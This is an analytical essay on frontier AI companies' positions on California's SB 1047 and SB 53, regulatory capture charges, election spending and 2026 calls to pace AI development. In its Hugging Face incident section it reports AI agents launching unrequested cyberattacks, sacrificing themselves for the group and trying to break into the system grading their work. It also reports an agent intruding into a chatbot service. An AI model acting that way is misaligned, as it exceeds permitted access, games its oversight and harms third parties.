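Anthropic did not support the original bill. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee that the risks were real and that companies did not have enough incentive to manage them without regulation. But it objected to letting the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong ones.

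Anthropic proposed that every company training a model for more than $100 million be required to publish a safety plan but be free to choose its contents. The state could punish a company for having no plan or lying about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic admitted that courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, but it thought AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse to help.

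Liability after the event works poorly for very large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. It would not spend $1 billion to remove the risk, even though society would gain ten times as much. Rules that apply before any harm occurs can correct this if officials know what to require.

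Anthropic promised to support the bill if lawmakers accepted all its amendments, and said it might or might not support it if they accepted only some. Lawmakers accepted some, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
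|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, but another state agency gets some of its powers |
| Allow lawsuits before any harm only over missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophes | Fewer such lawsuits, but the attorney general can still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding liability | Accepted |
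| Cover an adapted model only if the extra training costs at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Threshold set at $10 million |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Not accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud-computing companies | Not accepted |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements about safety plans or failure to follow them | Not accepted |

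In the letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It gave this lukewarm support after helping to weaken the bill. But it was also backing rules that would bind it, against the wishes of most of its industry.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, which the federal government understood better than a state could. It said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. OpenAI also endorsed a congresswoman's warning that companies might not release their models in the state.

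This was a milder version of what Altman had said in London, and it had a similar weakness. Wiener replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so moving their headquarters would not exempt them. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he also said that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision. He was nearly right, as OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but not to the plans themselves.

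The bill was milder than Altman's 2023 proposal in one important way, because it required independent audits but no licence. OpenAI could answer that Altman had asked for a federal agency, and a company can consistently prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But the bills in Congress that OpenAI praised in its letter dealt with education, access to research resources and backing for the government's AI safety institute, and none would have set up a licensing system. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about the government, but by then OpenAI had also become a much larger business with more to lose from a delay.

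Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that all three companies feared the bill would hamper innovation. Meta also argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and change, because developers might be liable for what other people did with the models. Meta's position was at least consistent with Zuckerberg's long record of playing down fears about AI, but Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Signing it did not commit them to supporting any particular bill, but it was far less of a burden to them than SB 1047 would have been.

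Elon Musk said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, and that governments regulate other products that might endanger the public. His AI company, xAI, was building models large enough for the bill to cover. He was also suing OpenAI, a rival that disliked the bill, so he may not have minded seeing it pass.

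### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, with 41 votes to 9 in the Assembly. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether people were using a model for something risky, and said regulation should rest on better evidence about how AI was developing.

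Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he shared the industry's worry about innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. It is unclear from his message how much the companies' lobbying influenced him.

The bill's supporters had included the size threshold so that the rules would not burden start-ups, but Newsom gave it as a reason for rejecting the bill. A year later he signed a much less demanding law that also applied only to very large models, so the threshold probably was not his decisive objection.

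### SB 53, 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener used their report in writing SB 53. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the bill was meant to write into law safety commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, so that companies would compete under the same rules. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also backed SB 53, as did the Secure AI Project.

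The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May (California Legislature, 2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

Lawmakers weakened the bill late in the session. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed protection for contractors who report dangers, and stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of models used only inside the company, though they would have to give the state confidential summaries. The Assembly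 passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his earlier veto.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than $100 million to train a model | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
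| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Frontier developers in favour | Anthropic and Musk, both cautiously | Anthropic |
| Result | Vetoed | Signed |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that powerful AI would arrive before Washington acted. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August it had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by signing the EU's code of practice for AI or an agreement with the federal government.

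SB 53 closely resembles much of what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including companies' freedom to choose the contents of their safety plans and the 15 days they have to report most serious incidents. But the law leaves out liability for a catastrophe that a poor safety plan helped cause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. By that reasoning, the law it endorsed a year later was inadequate. Anthropic may have accepted it as the best law California was likely to pass. The law would also have suited a company that wanted a reputation for supporting regulation without the burden of liability.

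### The charge of regulatory capture

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups, used Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to argue against companies that ask for AI rules. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from competition by start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen wanted big AI companies to be free to build as fast as they liked, as long as the government did not protect them from competitors.

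In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described his fear of AI. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. He added that Anthropic preferred a national standard to state laws and that SB 53 exempted companies below its revenue threshold.

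Sacks and Andreessen had their own financial interests, since both had built their careers investing in technology companies that regulation might restrict. Their accusation could still be right, and the two California bills can be used to test it.

### Testing the charge on the two bills

SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups at the time. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that most smaller companies were exempt because few spent that much on training a model, or $10 million on adapting one. SB 53 does put some duties on smaller companies that train frontier models, but few start-ups can afford to train one. Neither bill required a licence, so no official could have kept a new company out of the market by refusing one. Andreessen's warning about a cartel fits Altman's 2023 proposal better than it fits either bill.

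Start-ups exempt from SB 1047 might still have suffered indirectly. Many build products on open models from companies such as Meta, and they would have lost a cheap supply if the bill had led Meta to stop releasing them. KQED reported that the computer scientist Andrew Ng worried about start-ups hiring lawyers, auditors and consultants to deal with legal ambiguities and hypothetical risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, however, SB 1047 would not create exorbitant costs for start-ups that wanted to train large models.

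Anthropic called the cost of complying with SB 1047 feasible for companies like itself, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure in their letters. A fixed cost would weigh most heavily on companies just above a law's threshold. If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.1%. The law could therefore be a modest obstacle for growing companies, though a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train frontier models.

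The list of opponents is harder to reconcile with the charge that SB 1047 favored established companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, and trade associations opposed both bills. The companies presumably expected SB 1047 to cost them more than they might gain from having fewer competitors.

Anthropic could have gained in a different way, by raising its large rivals' costs. It already had a safety policy, so a law requiring one would have added little to its own costs. It told Newsom that some companies still had no such policy and that others had been vague about theirs. Those companies would have had to do more to comply. This motive is plausible, and Wiener's phrase about a level playing field describes the same effect more favorably. But in July 2024 Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and no new agency, which a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have had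 little reason to do.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state laws is weak in California's case. Outside advocates sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic at first refused to support SB 1047, and it endorsed SB 53 more than three months after the state Senate had passed it unanimously. Anthropic and some of the advocates have had the same wealthy backers, which might explain their similar views but does not show that Anthropic directed the campaigns. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his foundation has given money to the Center for AI Safety.

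Anthropic influenced both laws, and a company that helps write the rules it must follow can shape them for its own benefit. In California, its influence mostly made the rules lighter for every large developer. Perhaps the public should have worried less about Anthropic shutting out start-ups and more that even the most supportive company would accept only rules it already found easy to follow.

### Money for elections

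By the time Newsom signed SB 53, AI companies and investors had begun to spend heavily on elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. It wanted a single national AI policy instead of different state laws. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry and gave them tens of millions of dollars.

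Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill with aims similar to SB 53's. Opposing him might discourage other legislators from proposing such laws, since few state politicians can expect to match the spending of a group with $125 million.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Public First supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes strong rules of its own. The group hoped to raise between $50 million and $75 million, which would still leave it with much less than Leading the Future.

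Anthropic's $20 million gift cost more than a public statement, and it helped opponents of a group with allies in the White House. But it was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company raised from investors the same month. Anthropic could have given a sum that small because it feared AI, wanted to burden its rivals or wanted to protect its reputation.

The spending on the other side is equally hard to interpret. Brockman gave personally, not on behalf of OpenAI, and a donor can believe that AI is dangerous and still want a single federal law. That explanation would be more convincing if Leading the Future's backers had pushed Congress equally hard for strict safety rules.

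## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers began calling for the development of AI itself to slow, which neither of California's bills would have required. Most wanted pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their own work but kept releasing models. Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before its chief executive made his most detailed appeal.

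### June: AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 4 June essay by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Clark and Favaro wrote that this had not happened yet but that Claude was taking over more and more of the company's research.

Their evidence came from Anthropic's own tests. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also studied 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos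 Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Clark and Favaro expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if systems existed for checking that they really had. They said such systems would be hard to build because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. One company could pause at once, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in front.

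The promise did not require Anthropic to do anything in June, because no such checking system existed and no rival had offered to stop. Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared three days after the company filed confidentially for its share sale.

OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), on 8 June. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow frontier work when necessary. The first of the company's three goals in the plan was to build an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need AI's help to solve alignment. If they are right, a developer has to build some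 of the dangerous capability to study how to control it, but the belief is also very convenient for a company that wants to build that capability anyway.

### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's first essay

That summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what is called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, that some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and that the group tried to break into the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the attacks did little economic damage. Amodei added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

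OpenAI moved engineers onto security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to do so, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report linking this pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task.

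Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in early September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he also wanted the companies' safety policies to become widely mandatory, with enforcement by auditors, governments or international bodies.

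In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

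He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of that time. He argued that current models provide a lot of evidence, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Without this argument he would face a charge of inconsistency, but it also means that he put the right time to slow down after Anthropic had reached the frontier.

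The essay set out three steps. First, Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

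Altman wrote within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". These endorsements committed nobody to a date or a speed. Altman went further two days after the essay. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he accepted that pacing would make progress slower than it could be. He also said OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a structured argument that something is safe enough to do, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

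Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies had continued to release advanced models. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the release did not break a promise, but it does show that the essay required little immediate change from Anthropic.

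### The White House accord

On 29 September the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement to "self-police". According to Amodei's later essay, the accord also encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators.

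The accord had no deadlines that outsiders could hold the companies to until December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will easily be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to judge how much the auditor is allowed to see.

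Under Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation, a company might have signed to head off a law. That motive fits a company that signed and then argued that the accord was enough. It fits Anthropic less well, because two months after signing, Amodei asked Congress for much stricter rules and wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The administration may also have had a reason to prefer an accord, since, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

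### Evaluators inside the companies

Giving evaluators access was the only step in the September essay that Anthropic promised to take on its own. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company followed its own safety rules, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it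 to delay publication.

Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but judges that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks the companies found they had intellectual property to protect, which makes access expensive and annoying to provide, even with good intentions. The right to redact matters, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November study showed.

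Even this partial access is better evidence of sincerity than the endorsements, because six outsiders who can publish without the company's permission might embarrass it at a bad moment, as METR did just before the share sale. The access also spread quickly, with OpenAI making its agreements two months after Amodei's essay. Amodei has long argued that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safer practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. OpenAI's agreements fit this theory, although the accord and the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI other reasons to make them.

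### November: a delay and a request for a law

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the safety work is not good enough in January.

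Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. However, outsiders cannot easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It adds that the company had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. That filing is the stronger evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in it could bring a lawsuit.

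WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the essay, because index funds also had to buy the shares that afternoon, when the index company MSCI added them to its global indexes. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Mynavi News links these falls to a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this much faster.

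Anthropic will also test a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period.

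A wait of 14 days slows research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 7 days with the shorter wait and 45 with the longer one. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

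The waiting period is one of five principles that he wants in a federal law. The others would require developers to

- assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it;
- submit to tests and audits by the government or by organisations it licenses;
- accept embedded evaluators;
- meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, or let an agency block its training or use.

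He wants the law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and Brockman that proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor what its models were doing, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

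OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The memo's warning is as grave as Amodei's, but the memo contains no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so a company could support it without knowing what it would have to give up.

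The table sorts the two companies' statements by what each would require.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that did not depend on others | Evaluator access; pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; 14-day wait | September pause in training and testing; safety cases; evaluator access |
| Conditional promises | Slow down or pause if rivals verifiably do (June) | None with a stated trigger |
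| Proposals for coordination | Common limits among companies in democracies; talks with China | Shared capability thresholds; an international organisation able to slow development |
| Requests for law | Five principles, including a 60- to 90-day wait | Consistent federal safety requirements |

Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like DuPont's pledge to give up CFCs, this promise leaves the company to decide when the evidence of danger is strong enough, and Anthropic has a great deal to lose by stopping.

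### Why a worried company might keep racing

Altman and Brockman presented OpenAI's September pause as a choice the company had to make without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards, and one that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A simple game illustrates this problem. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented and count everything the companies care about, including profit and their own share of any catastrophe.

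| What the companies do | Payoff to company A with no law | Payoff to company A if every racer loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 |

Company B's payoffs are the same with the names reversed. With no law, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down.

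A law that takes 2 from each company that races makes slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does. If B slows down, A now gets 3 by slowing down and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and loses 1 by racing. Both companies therefore slow down, and both are better off than before the law. So a company can sincerely want a law that would restrain it and still race until the law passes.

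The law also needs inspectors to catch companies that race. If they would catch only half, the expected penalty is 1, the same as a company's gain from racing, so slowing down is no longer clearly better. This is why Amodei made evaluators his first step and called them the key to verifying any later promise. The White House accord changes the payoffs only if a company would lose more than 1 in reputation or government favour by breaking it.

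The game exaggerates by giving companies only two choices. Real companies can slow down a little, as Anthropic did for six weeks, and see whether anyone follows. Such small steps would be less risky, as they would have been in the talks over the Baruch Plan. But the companies would have to see each other's steps. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. When OpenAI paused in September, the companies had not agreed on how Anthropic could verify the pause or how OpenAI could know whether Anthropic would pause in return.

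### What conduct would show

A company with no fear of AI could ask for the same law. Suppose it values an unrestrained race at 2, because it expects no catastrophe, and the law at 3, because the cost of tests and evaluators would keep new competitors out. It too would ask for the law, and would race until the law passed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on his long experience of corporate spin to judge that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. He may well be right, but outsiders would learn more from conduct that would make sense for a worried company but not for an opportunistic one.

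The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed one such test in June, in a passage that Willison reproduced. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but would give everyone else access. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That claim is too strong, since a rival could use the model to overtake its maker. Howard does not want AI development to slow down and meant to show that Anthropic was not acting on its stated beliefs. The 14-day wait is a small version of his proposal, but it does not give rivals access. A company that feared only for its market share would be unwilling to extend the wait to several months on its own, though a company worried about AI's dangers might also refuse, for the reason illustrated by the game.

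Private lobbying is informative because companies have less reason to perform for the public when they do it. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have replaced some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days later, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the wording on state laws.

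Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for an agency that could block models before any danger was imminent, and for states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Anthropic may have drafted a bill it thought Congress would pass, then changed its mind as evidence of faster progress came in. It may also have preferred a weak bill and changed its position when the leak embarrassed it. If its lobbyists now promote the stricter version in private, the first explanation will become much more likely.

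January will provide another test of Anthropic's motives. If a rival releases a better model before Anthropic has finished its security work, an opportunistic company in its position would declare the work complete and start pretraining on schedule. A longer delay would be costly and hard to explain as advertising.

### Hoax, fixed costs and China

Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the charge of opportunism, this is a claim about the danger itself. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and the attacks by OpenAI's agents are evidence that the two problems Amodei described exist, but neither shows that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's position had shifted by early November, when he was saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave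 the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

David Sacks objected more specifically to the November essay. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture and argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about new companies trying to reach the frontier, which would face the same overheads as Anthropic with a fraction of its money.

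Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. If so, a business that adapts a small model for its own use would not need an embedded evaluator. But that depends on how the law defines a frontier model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column very hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic's sample legislation defined it as one trained with 10^25 calculations. It also reports that today's leading models use about 100 times as many, and that California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than Anthropic's. If the report is accurate and no other exemption applied, Sacks has a reasonable complaint about the draft. Congress could address it by raising the threshold and keep the rest of the plan.

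The waiting period also differs from testing and audits because it most burdens the companies whose new models speed up their research most. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic would be one of them. A company that wanted only to burden small rivals would have little reason to propose a waiting period, though one might still suit a leading company that feared a rival was about to overtake it.

Hot Air also objects that the law would bind only American companies, while Chinese companies would continue. Amodei answered that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With the earlier figures, four 90-day waits in a year would delay an American company by about two months if each new model made its researchers 20% faster. If each model doubled their speed, the delay would be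 six months, which could be the whole lead.

He therefore wants to keep American export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it. China's foreign ministry responded to his September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Soviet officials had made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. The two governments have taken at least one smaller step. In September they arranged for a hotline to report AI incidents, which both can use without giving up their positions in the AI race.

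Other critics think the plan asks for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw superintelligence.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Six days after Amodei's September essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Such an agreement could hurt customers much as an agreement to raise prices would, because they would get a weaker product for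 the same money.

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets companies copy one another as long as each makes its own decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that people who allege a conspiracy must offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour is not enough. Altman's public statement that he agreed with Amodei helps the subscribers. It helps the defence that neither man said how much anyone would slow down, and that Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests he did not think the companies had already arranged it. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that autumn also help the defence, though critics cite them as evidence that the calls to slow down were insincere.

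An actual agreement between companies might be illegal under antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies have much more freedom to ask the government for a law together, even one that would limit competition, because the courts generally protect such requests. Of the approaches in the table, acting alone and asking for legislation are therefore legally safer than a conditional promise between rivals, although the game suggests that such a promise could help both companies and the public if the danger is real.

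Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a law, and that OpenAI would mainly need government help with international coordination. The two positions overlap, since a company can hire auditors and write safety cases without consulting a rival. It would need more legal protection to discuss with rivals when each company will start its next training run or how long each will hold back a new model.

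A waiver could also give the companies cover to discuss prices and products, or to agree on standards that newcomers cannot meet. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

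## Campaigners, independent scientists and employees who resign

Campaigners and independent scientists asked for a pause in AI development in 2023, three years before the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Outside advocates like these do not build or sell AI, so they cannot promise to stop building it or threaten to continue. Employees who resign over safety know some of what a developer knows, but they can withhold only their own work.

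| | Frontier developer | Outside advocate | Employee who resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know | Unreleased models and internal tests | Published research and what developers disclose | What they saw before leaving |
| What they may gain if people believe them | Investment, customers and a say in the rules | Donations, influence and jobs | Attention and perhaps a new career |
| What they ask for | Mostly pacing | Anything from better tests to a permanent ban | Often a halt or stricter rules |
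| Who would bear the cost | The developer and its rivals | Mainly the companies and people who would have benefited from AI | Mainly former employers, and the speaker too if they kept shares |
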